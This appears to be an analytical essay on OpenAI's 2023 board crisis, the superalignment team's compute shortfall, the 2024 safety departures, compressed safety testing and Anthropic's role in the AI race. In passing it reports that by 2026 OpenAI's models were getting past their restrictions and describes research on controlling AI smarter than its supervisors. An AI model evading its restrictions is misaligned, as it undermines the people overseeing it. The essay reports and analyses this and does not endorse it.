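On Thursday 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). They announced this on Friday 17 November, writing that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had hindered their ability to do their job. They gave no examples. They also removed Brockman from the board but wanted him to stay at the company. He resigned that evening. Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year, heard the news only minutes before the public did.

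By Saturday, investors including the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were pressing for Altman's return, and the directors were discussing it with him. According to Sutskever's deposition, which a forum user later posted as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever also recalled a proposal that weekend for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He opposed it, but remembered the other directors as much more favourable. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

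On Sunday the talks with Altman broke down. The directors issued a second statement standing by their decision and saying that his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Murati, who had been trying to bring Altman back, refused to sign it. That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

Early on Monday 20 November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. OpenAI's staff then sent the board a letter threatening to join them there unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. About 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed by that morning. Field puts the final number at more than 750, and some other tallies are slightly lower, but all of them exceed 95% of employees. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever,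 who had voted to dismiss Altman four days earlier, also signed.

Late on 21 November, San Francisco time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, when Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo also joined.

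### Denials of a safety motive

OpenAI's managers denied that safety was the motive. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the decision had nothing to do with the company's safety practices, and blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. But Lightcap hadn't been present when the board made its decision, and he had customers to reassure. Shear was better placed to know, because he had asked about the reasons before he took the job. He wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety, and that he wouldn't have accepted the post without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. The word "specific" leaves some room for a more general worry about safety, but a board that wanted to stop releases would be unlikely to support selling the models.

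The most thorough denial came from the law firm WilmerHale, which a special committee of the new board hired in December 2023. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the decision arose from a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. They also found that the directors had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not require it.

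The committee worked for the board that had replaced the directors under review, and OpenAI published only a summary of the report, so outsiders can't see how the lawyers handled evidence against their findings. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. In response to the findings, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable.

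Still, the directors' testimony agrees with WilmerHale on the main point. Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause", according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to the board's oversight. McCauley listed resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. She also said the board had heard of a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. In the testimony that reporters relayed, neither director named a model she had wanted to stop.

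Sutskever's evidence is more detailed. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors at their request, most likely D'Angelo's. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever told Musk's lawyer that he had thought Altman should be dismissed. He sent the memo as a disappearing email, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

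Most of the complaints in Sutskever's memo that the lawyers raised with him had little to do with dangerous AI. One section alleged that Altman had played executives off against each other. Another accused him of subtle retaliation after Murati gave him critical feedback. A third described Altman telling Sutskever and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how he would run the company. Sutskever was a party to that dispute, so the memo was partly a record of his own grievances.

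The timing of Altman's removal also counts against an urgent fear of losing control. Sutskever had considered removing him for at least a year. Reuters reported from the trial that Sutskever had spent about that long gathering evidence, but in his deposition he rejected the word "planning" because removal had not been feasible. It became feasible when several directors left and Altman's friends no longer obviously had a majority. If Sutskever had thought a particular model was about to escape human control, he could have raised it at any board meeting during that year, but he seems to have been waiting for enough votes to remove Altman.

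Murati supplied most of Sutskever's screenshots. In September 2022 she had complained in writing about constant panic, shifting priorities and a "do-everything and do it fast" approach. This comes close to objecting to the pace. But in her deposition she called her concerns "completely management related", and she had asked Altman to lead more clearly but had not asked him to hold anything back.

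### The Q* report

On 22 November 2023, the day Altman's return became public, Reuters published a more alarming explanation of his dismissal. Two unnamed sources said that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board beforehand, warning of a powerful discovery that they believed could threaten humanity. The sources connected the discovery with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which could reportedly solve some school-level mathematics problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers who wrote it did not respond to questions.

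A source soon told The Verge that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the decision. Altman later called the Q* story an "unfortunate leak", which suggests that the project existed, but he did not confirm that anyone had warned the directors about it.

The sworn evidence does not support the Reuters account of the letter. Lawyers asked Sutskever at length what he had told the directors and where he had got the information, and in the released pages he described screenshots, personnel disputes and a safety procedure. WilmerHale's finding about safety also contradicts the Reuters account, unless the firm missed the letter or thought it unimportant. Employees may well have written something, since researchers at OpenAI often worried about their own results, but nobody has shown that it reached the directors and influenced their vote.

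Reuters reported in 2024 that Q* had become Strawberry, the project behind o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview of o1 that September. If fear of Q* caused the dismissal, the objection delayed the technology by less than ten months, and probably not at all.

### Safety approvals the directors could not rely on

Some of the alleged dishonesty did concern safety. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft committee, the Deployment Safety Board, reviewed new models and features before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this account, which comes from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. Hagey also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without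 the committee's approval, and that Altman didn't mention this to the directors.

The second case involved GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced eleven days before the board dismissed Altman. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether the lawyer Jason Kwon thought the model needed to go before the safety committee. Murati later testified under oath about what looks like the same episode. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the review. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said no.

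Sutskever's evidence on this episode is much weaker. He had never spoken to Kwon about it, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. He had believed Murati, and it had not occurred to him to check her account. To his knowledge, nobody on the board spoke to some of the witnesses his memo named. WilmerHale likewise found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

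Musk's lawyers went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. They put this to their expert on nonprofit governance, David Schizer of Columbia Law School, who answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. But the lawyers had asked him to assume that their account was true, so his answer isn't evidence that OpenAI skipped the review.

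Altman denied the general charge. He attributed the conflict to "misunderstandings" and testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Several incidents are harder to explain as honest mistakes than one, but the public evidence on the GPT-4 additions is an account of what Toner found, and on GPT-4 Turbo it is mainly Murati's word against Altman's. All the main witnesses had a personal interest in the matter. Murati was running a competing AI company by the time she testified. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, which might have made him gentler on it.

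The directors were also used to hearing about products late. Toner testified that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, and that this didn't surprise her (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). ChatGPT used technology OpenAI had already released in other forms, and few people there expected it to matter much. Even so, the board was in a poor position to supervise future products if it learned about the company's most important one from social media.

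### Whether distrust was a safety objection

People who think that the crisis was about safety and people who think it was about honesty can partly agree. Toner set out the connection in a 2024 podcast, where she said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. The directors could not then know how well those processes worked. Her argument has roughly these steps:

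1. The board has a duty to check that OpenAI develops AI safely.
2. It depends on the chief executive for most of what it knows about this.
3. The chief executive has given it false information, including information about safety reviews.
4. So it cannot do its duty while he remains in charge.

A hypothetical example shows why a few false reports do so much damage. Suppose a safety committee approves nine out of ten new features. If the chief executive reports approval only when the committee has given it, the directors can be certain that any feature he calls approved has passed. If he reports approval for all ten, they can be only 90% sure about each one, the same as if he had said nothing, and they can't tell which one the committee did not approve. The features may all be harmless, but the directors are no longer usefully overseeing them.

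This account fits the documents well. In their first statement, the directors said Altman's lack of candour had hindered them in carrying out their responsibilities, and WilmerHale concluded that the statement gave their reasons accurately. WilmerHale could be right that no product-safety concern prompted the decision even if the directors thought their ability to protect safety was at stake. McCauley linked the board's role to safety in her testimony, describing growing doubts about whether the board was exercising meaningful oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

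The argument is weaker as a justification for dismissal. If the directors mainly feared false reports about safety reviews, they could have ordered the safety committee to report to them directly, which would have been quicker and much less dangerous to the company. Perhaps they thought, as Sutskever evidently did, that Altman would obstruct any such arrangement. But their decision to dismiss him suggests that they were responding to the whole list of complaints, much of which would have troubled the board of a company in any industry.

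At least one director also had a personal stake in the decision. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed removing her with Altman and at one point supported doing so. A few weeks later Toner voted to dismiss Altman. This is a reason not to rely on her account alone, though it doesn't show that she acted to save her seat.

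The directors' behaviour after the vote is some evidence of a deeper fear. In a text message during the crisis, Murati told Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and just didn't want his "hand on agi". The directors then appointed Shear, who had said publicly two months earlier that he favoured slowing AI development sharply. Most of them were also open to a merger with Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. Toner's willingness to see the company destroyed makes more sense if she thought AGI in the wrong hands would be worse than no OpenAI.

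I don't think this shows fear of losing control in the sense of people being unable to correct or stop an AI system. The fear Murati reported was about Altman. Someone can think an untrustworthy person shouldn't be in charge of a powerful technology and still expect it to do exactly what he tells it to. The choice of Shear and the merger talks with Anthropic are also ambiguous evidence, since the directors urgently needed someone to run the company and Sutskever didn't know which side had proposed the merger.

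The directors most likely dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, and at least Toner and McCauley probably found that distrust intolerable because of OpenAI's mission. The evidence does not show that any of them wanted to delay a particular model. Since nobody on the board tried to stop a release, the crisis is a poor test of whether a board can stop a dangerous one, though it is a better test of whether directors can remove a chief executive they think they cannot supervise.

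### Why formal authority failed

Nobody had the legal power to overturn the vote. Investors had no seats on the board, and the four directors could have stayed as long as they liked. They gave in because almost all of the company's employees were about to leave.

The directors' silence after the vote did much of the damage. They had good reason to keep their plans secret beforehand, since Altman might have organised against them. But afterwards they needed allies, and when staff asked what he had done, the board gave them only a phrase about candour. WilmerHale found that the directors had given key stakeholders no notice and had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever told lawyers that the process had been rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

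Altman's side explained itself more easily than the board did. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning employees to say that there had been "an evil coup". Murati was best able to answer this, because staff knew her and her complaints had helped to persuade the board, but she did not tell staff about her part in the decision. Toner testified that Murati had held back to see which side would win, without realising that her own support could settle it. This may be unfair. Murati had asked Altman to manage better, which isn't the same as asking the board to dismiss him, and the directors had made her responsible for a decision that she hadn't taken. Still, their case depended heavily on Murati, and they had not secured her support.

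Employees had a financial reason to want Altman's dismissal reversed. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of staff shares valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many employees stood to become rich, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. It is impossible to know how many signed the letter for this reason. Sutskever denied having worried about his own shares, although his lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth. He said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Loyalty to Altman, anger at the lack of reasons for the dismissal and pressure from colleagues would also have encouraged employees to sign.

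Microsoft then made it easy to leave. Employees who resign over a principle normally have to find new jobs and may scatter across several companies. Nadella offered the entire staff jobs in one place, under the leader they wanted, at a company that already supplied OpenAI's computing power. His offer made the threat in their letter believable overnight. Hirschman thought that the possibility of exit could strengthen voice, and here it did, but the employees used their voice against the board, the only people at OpenAI with the authority to restrain its chief executive.

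At the trial, Nadella denied having demanded Altman's reinstatement. He said Microsoft had wanted clarity from the board and had made contingency plans to hire OpenAI's people, ABC7 News reported. In Altman's messages from the time, Nadella plays a more active part. On Sunday night, Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to some compromise, which Altman and Nadella had said didn't work. Nadella may be right that he never made a demand, but he had little need to make one after offering everyone at OpenAI a job.

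Investors and staff had shown that they could reverse the most important decision a board can make, firing the chief executive, and the next directors would have known this before they considered firing another. But the nonprofit still had some authority. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman had to accept an investigation and spent almost four months off the board. The Scientific American opinion article *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* went too far in arguing that venture capitalists and Microsoft now controlled OpenAI, whatever its legal structure, and that the board was entirely subordinate to Altman.

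The change of directors also affected who would hear future objections. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried the new members lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones who left. Her worry seems fair for the nine months until August 2024, when OpenAI partly addressed it by appointing Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies AI safety, to the board.

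### What happened to OpenAI's pace

If the crisis slowed OpenAI, the effect might appear in its release dates. These are the main public releases and announcements in the twelve months before and after the dismissal.

| Before 17 November 2023 | After 17 November 2023 |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022: ChatGPT | 21 November 2023: voice conversation for free users of ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023: GPT-4 | 10 January 2024: GPT Store, a marketplace for customised chatbots |
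| 28 August 2023: ChatGPT Enterprise | 15 February 2024: preview of Sora, a video generator, for selected testers |
| 25 September 2023: voice and image input for ChatGPT announced | 13 May 2024: GPT-4o |
| 19 October 2023: DALL·E 3, an image generator, in ChatGPT | 18 July 2024: GPT-4o mini |
| 6 November 2023: GPT-4 Turbo | 12 September 2024: preview of o1 |
| | 31 October 2024: ChatGPT search |

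OpenAI continued to release products during the crisis, giving free users voice conversation on the Tuesday, when most of its staff were threatening to resign and it had its third chief executive in five days. The intervals between its main language models then got shorter. GPT-4 Turbo came 237 days after GPT-4, GPT-4o came 189 days after that, and the preview of o1 followed 122 days later.

One product, the GPT Store, did come out late. OpenAI had promised it for November, but in early December it told developers to expect the store in the new year because "a few unexpected things" had kept it busy. The store opened 41 days after the end of November. The crisis probably caused some of the delay, but perhaps not all of it. Three days before the dismissal, OpenAI had stopped accepting new paying subscribers to ChatGPT because it couldn't keep up with demand, and this might have held up the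 store anyway. The store was a marketplace, so delaying it did not delay a more capable model.

The release dates can't show how fast OpenAI would have moved if the vote had never happened. Engineers plan and train models many months ahead, so the releases of early 2024 mostly reflect decisions from before the crisis. The trend also depends on which models one counts. GPT-4o was cheaper and faster than GPT-4 Turbo but not dramatically more capable, and OpenAI didn't release a model called GPT-5 until August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. If one counts only GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI seems to have moved slowly. The dates also don't show how carefully OpenAI tested each model, which its staff soon complained about.

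It is even harder to say what would have happened if the directors had held firm. Shear might have slowed the work, given his stated views, although he had also said he supported selling OpenAI's models. But most of the researchers would probably have gone to Microsoft, which had the money, the computing power and extensive rights to OpenAI's technology. They would have lost some months to the move, then built similar models for a public company whose directors had no duty to put a charitable mission ahead of shareholders.

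## Whether the 2024 departures slowed OpenAI

In November 2023 almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave together, and the board gave in within days. The safety researchers who quit in 2024 left separately over several months, and few of them had much say over the release schedule even while they worked there. Their departure could slow OpenAI only if the company needed them. In July 2023 OpenAI had called their research critical to its mission and promised a great deal of computing power for it.

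### The promise of computing power

Engineers commonly correct a model by asking people to judge its answers, then training it to give more of the kind they prefer. That stops working when the model understands the task better than the judges. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to find a way to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people within four years. Part of the plan was to deliberately train misaligned models to test whether the team's methods detected them.

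OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly time on specialised chips. The promise covered a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. People often shorten it to 20% of OpenAI's computing power, which would have been far more, because OpenAI was sure to secure much more during the four years.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by then. It would have to give the safety work 20 units over four years. If the company used 50 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would use 750 units over the same period. OpenAI could then keep its promise while giving the safety work less than 3% of the computing power it used.

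*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024, in Fortune) cites half a dozen people familiar with the superalignment team who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. The article reports that OpenAI reviewed its computing budgets every quarter and gave the team far less than it expected. The team also asked repeatedly for "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between budgets, and executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, but Mira Murati and others took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI answered Kahn's questions.

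His sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. They agreed about the shortfall, but whether OpenAI had broken its promise is less clear. One of them said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 5% in each of the four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the last year. Under the second schedule, OpenAI would have owed the team little by the time it dissolved it, after ten months. OpenAI had also said that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company. Executives had publicly called this research critical but kept turning down the researchers' requests for chips, which is stronger evidence about OpenAI's priorities than the percentage is.

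Kahn's sources differed on when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after the board crisis, while another said the team had been short from the start. Both could be true. The sources said Sutskever was the only member with enough standing to argue successfully for the team's share, and he was no longer there after November 2023.

### Who left, and why

Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI about six months before he formally left. Some press reports said he was running the superalignment team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to the team's work and played no part in directing it. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

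Leike resigned the same week and was much less polite. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had spent months "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute for crucial research. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other jobs in the company.

Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and said that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work. They also described a different kind of safety work, which relied much more on testing the models under development and less on theories about controlling future ones. This is a respectable position, since tests on a real model can reveal things nobody would have guessed. But the contrast is a little unfair to the superalignment team, which also ran experiments. In its best-known paper, from December 2023, the team used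 a weak model to supervise a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The strong model outperformed its supervisor, though it did not do as well as it could have if trained on correct answers.

Other safety researchers were leaving too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, had quit in April because he had lost trust in the leadership to handle AGI responsibly. In August he estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). This is the most widely quoted figure for the losses.

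That is a loss of nearly half, but Kokotajlo had been gone for four months when he gave the figure, and he was using his own idea of who counted as an AGI safety researcher. Some members of the disbanded team had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. He said he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons for leaving, though he suspected that most shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it.

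At least one person on Goldman's list publicly gave a different reason for leaving. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said when he left for Anthropic that August that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He added that he wasn't leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to alignment research. He may have been tactful, as people often are about an old employer, but his statement is a reason not to count all 14 departures as protests.

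Kokotajlo described the exits as uncoordinated, with people "sort of individually giving up". By leaving separately, they lost most of their bargaining power. Fourteen people were less than 2% of OpenAI's staff at the time of the board crisis. None of the accounts describes the researchers threatening to leave together unless OpenAI postponed a model or gave them their computing chips.

### How long OpenAI tested its models

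The departures didn't visibly interrupt OpenAI's releases. It released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, about four months after dissolving the Superalignment team. But the people who left had complained about rushed work as well as speed, so their departures might have affected how long OpenAI spent on safety testing even if they didn't delay releases.

The most damaging account concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarises a Washington Post report from that July. Three people told the Post that the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks so that OpenAI could meet the launch date its leaders had chosen. OpenAI invited staff to the launch party before the tests began, then completed the tests in a single week. One of the sources said, "We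 basically failed at the process."

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, partly confirmed this, telling the Post that the timing had been "squeezed" (Washington Examiner, *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*). A company spokesman conceded that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that OpenAI had cut corners (Windows Central, *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*).

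The week covered only part of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, its published account of the model's risks, describes more than 100 outside red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) working in four phases from early March to late June, about ten weeks before the launch and six after. Many of them tested unfinished versions, though, and that doesn't make up for a rushed check of the model OpenAI released.

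The complaints were similar a year later. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with o3, its next major reasoning model. They had had six months with GPT-4, and one person who tested that model said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

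| Model | Reported testing time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Six months | Time for evaluations before release |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | One week | New tests for catastrophic risks |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Early March to late June | Outside red teamers, partly after the launch |
| o3 (April 2025) | Less than a week | Safety checks by some of the testers |

These figures measure different things, so it would be wrong to say testing fell from 26 weeks to one, but the reports agree that testing time fell. OpenAI's answer about automation is reasonable for tests it already knows how to run, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. It is less convincing for dangers nobody has thought of yet. If testers needed two months to notice something in GPT-4, a faster version of the old tests might have missed it.

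No comparable figure for OpenAI's 2026 models seems to be public. Such a figure would also mean less than it did in 2023, because OpenAI now does some of the checking earlier, through the safety cases it requires for research jobs. A short final test after months of scrutiny during training could be safer than a long test that starts when the model is finished, so anyone comparing the models would need to know about both the earlier checks and the final test.

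### Why before-and-after figures can't isolate the departures

GPT-4o came out the day before Sutskever announced that he was leaving, so the May resignations can't have caused the rushed testing. The same hurry more likely contributed to the resignations, since Leike complained about "shiny products" within days of the launch. If commercial pressure both sped up OpenAI's testing and drove away its safety staff, the two would happen together even if the departures had no effect.

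The start of the "after" period is also unclear. Sutskever stopped working in November 2023, Kokotajlo left in April 2024 and Schulman left in August. Starting the "after" period in May would count six months of Sutskever's absence as "before".

Meanwhile, OpenAI had a new board, more money, stronger competitors and a new kind of model, the reasoning model. Reasoning models improve partly through reinforcement learning on top of an existing model, so a company can produce a new version without repeating the most expensive stage of training. That alone could shorten the time between releases, regardless of who was in charge of safety.

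A researcher might try to avoid this problem by comparing OpenAI with a company that kept its safety staff. Suppose testing fell from 20 weeks to 4 at OpenAI and from 20 weeks to 6 at the other company. Competition and automation would presumably have shortened OpenAI's testing by 14 weeks anyway, so only the other 2 weeks could be attributed to the departures. Nobody appears to have published the figures needed for this comparison. The obvious company to compare with is Anthropic, but it was hiring the people OpenAI had lost. If they made Anthropic more careful, the comparison would exaggerate the harm to OpenAI. If they made Anthropic a faster competitor, they would be partly responsible for OpenAI's own pace.

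The totals can't show whether the departures slowed OpenAI, but a departure could change a company's pace in several ways. It leaves work undone, removes an objector from the company's arguments, and may give a rival a new employee or create a new rival. Some of these effects can slow the company, while others can speed it up.

### Work left undone

Kahn's source said that a shortage of compute had already stopped the superalignment team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas, so some work was going undone before anyone resigned. Dissolving the team made this worse. Collin Burns, first author of the paper on weak supervisors, was among those who had left by August.

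In the short run this probably helped OpenAI move faster, if it made any difference. The chips the team would have used could go to products, though the team had received so few that the gain must have been small. Nothing in the public accounts suggests a release was waiting for the team's results. The team's task was to work out how to control systems that didn't exist yet, and OpenAI didn't need to know that to sell GPT-4o.

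The departures may still have slowed OpenAI in the long run. Goldman points out that some of the best methods for controlling today's models came from people who were worried about AGI. Companies use these methods to stop chatbots from writing malware or abusing customers, and a model that can't be trusted to behave is difficult to sell. By 2026 OpenAI was halting training because its models got past their restrictions. The superalignment team might have prevented this if it had stayed together. But it had four years for a problem that nobody knew how to solve, and it quite possibly would not have finished before those models arrived, even with all its chips and members.

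The research also continued after the departures. Leike worked on much the same questions at Anthropic, where he said his new team would study how to supervise systems that people can't easily check. OpenAI can read what Anthropic publishes, but it lost Leike's advice about its own models and any findings that Anthropic kept to itself.

### Fewer objectors in the room

The people who left could no longer argue their case inside OpenAI, and Kokotajlo thought this was already changing opinion there. He told Goldman that people concerned with AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized" and that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks. He said the communications and lobbying departments had more influence over what was fit to publish. He also warned the remaining staff about groupthink, because colleagues and incentives shape which opinions seem reasonable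 in a company. If so, each resignation makes the remaining staff's objections seem slightly less reasonable.

OpenAI still had dissenters after the 2024 departures, although Hirschman and the pessimists would have expected the departures to weaken dissent there. In July 2026 Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. Sutskever signed it too (Willison, 2026). The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired that October had been objecting inside the company more than two years after Leike resigned. Either many worried people stayed after the departures, or the events of 2026 made others worried.

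Leadership of the safety teams was less stable. Heidecke, who had become head of safety systems in 2024, left as well in July 2026, after OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the safety teams now answered to Amelia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. OpenAI had now put its safety staff under a research leader twice in under two years. In the same week, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported that one of the company's top safety and policy executives would leave on 24 July.

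David Robinson left in the autumn. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* calls him the leader of the Safety Systems team, which is hard to reconcile with Jain's appointment, but he had certainly worked on the reports in which OpenAI describes its models' risks. A month before leaving, he wrote that OpenAI was changing significantly by the day, and that he didn't know whether it was changing fast enough. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, he explained his resignation in The Atlantic, blaming the company's culture and its unsafe approach to development. He wanted anyone building systems far beyond the present ones to wait for new science that could ensure more advanced models made safe decisions, which is very similar to what Leike had been hired to produce.

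Putting safety under research can weaken objections, because the same person now has to weigh a warning against her own department's deadlines. It can also strengthen them, since she can stop the work without first persuading another department. Glaese announced the August restrictions on training about a month into the new job, but they followed the attack on Hugging Face, so they don't show what she would have done about a warning if there had been no accident.

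### New rivals

The earliest departures may have affected OpenAI's pace the most. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI and started the company in 2021. Several of them had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, so they knew how to make a model more capable and why that might be dangerous. OpenAI lost some excellent researchers to a company that became its competitor, and by 2026 both companies were preparing to go public at about the same time.

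A company has more to lose by delaying a release when its competitors are stronger. There is some evidence that this affected OpenAI early on. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's managers had hurried to release ChatGPT a year earlier after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. The managers had other reasons to release it. But if the report is right, Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI partly because they wanted more caution, helped bring forward the product that started the commercial race.

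Sutskever also founded a company, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024. Its stated aim was to build a safe superintelligence and sell nothing before then, to protect the work from commercial pressure. Its founders still said they would advance the technology as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. A company with no products puts little pressure on OpenAI's release dates, but it competes for the same researchers and chips, and a breakthrough there would push other AI companies to move faster.

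Leike and Schulman strengthened an existing rival, Anthropic, though Schulman left after only about six months to join the company Murati had founded. Leike worked on alignment. A good alignment team helps a company sell its models, because businesses prefer models that follow instructions, even though one might expect alignment work to slow the race. Chang noted in 2026 that several more former OpenAI staff had moved to Anthropic. Researchers who make that move may well help the safer company succeed, but whether they make the world safer depends on what Anthropic does with its success.

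### Whether Anthropic sped up the race

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about the end of August 2026, first on training models to operate computers and later as head of a research infrastructure team. He left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic made the world better off. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, explains how he thinks sincere people ended up speeding up a race they feared.

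Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's staff and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, really want to protect the world. But if you think your company is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead seems good too, and you can justify giving up a safety principle to do so. He says that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. It later meant to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually came to think it desirable to advance towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. His examples of principles Anthropic gave up include its promise to pause, which it dropped in February 2026.

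He says Anthropic accelerated the race in three ways: it built some of the leading models, Chinese developers distilled those models by training their own on the answers, and its progress pushed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improvement. He adds that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its rivals, especially OpenAI and Altman, because its reason for staying ahead is that nobody else can be trusted to lead, and that reason weakens as the others seem more responsible. He noticed this in himself, and found it deeply unsettling to think that work he had been proud of might have done harm.

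Zarkesh's account of the reasoning inside Anthropic is the most valuable part of the letter, and other insiders agree with some of it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026, also described colleagues who thought they had to build AI because no one else would do it responsibly. Samuel Marks, who stayed at Anthropic and leads a safety team there, said developers continue because of commercial incentives and a belief that competitors are "less responsible", according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026).

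He has much less evidence about the size of the effect, and he doesn't estimate how many months Anthropic took off anyone's schedule. OpenAI and Google were already competing with each other, and Chinese companies could have distilled OpenAI's models if Anthropic's hadn't existed. It would be surprising if another leading company had made no difference, but everything he says is compatible with a small one.

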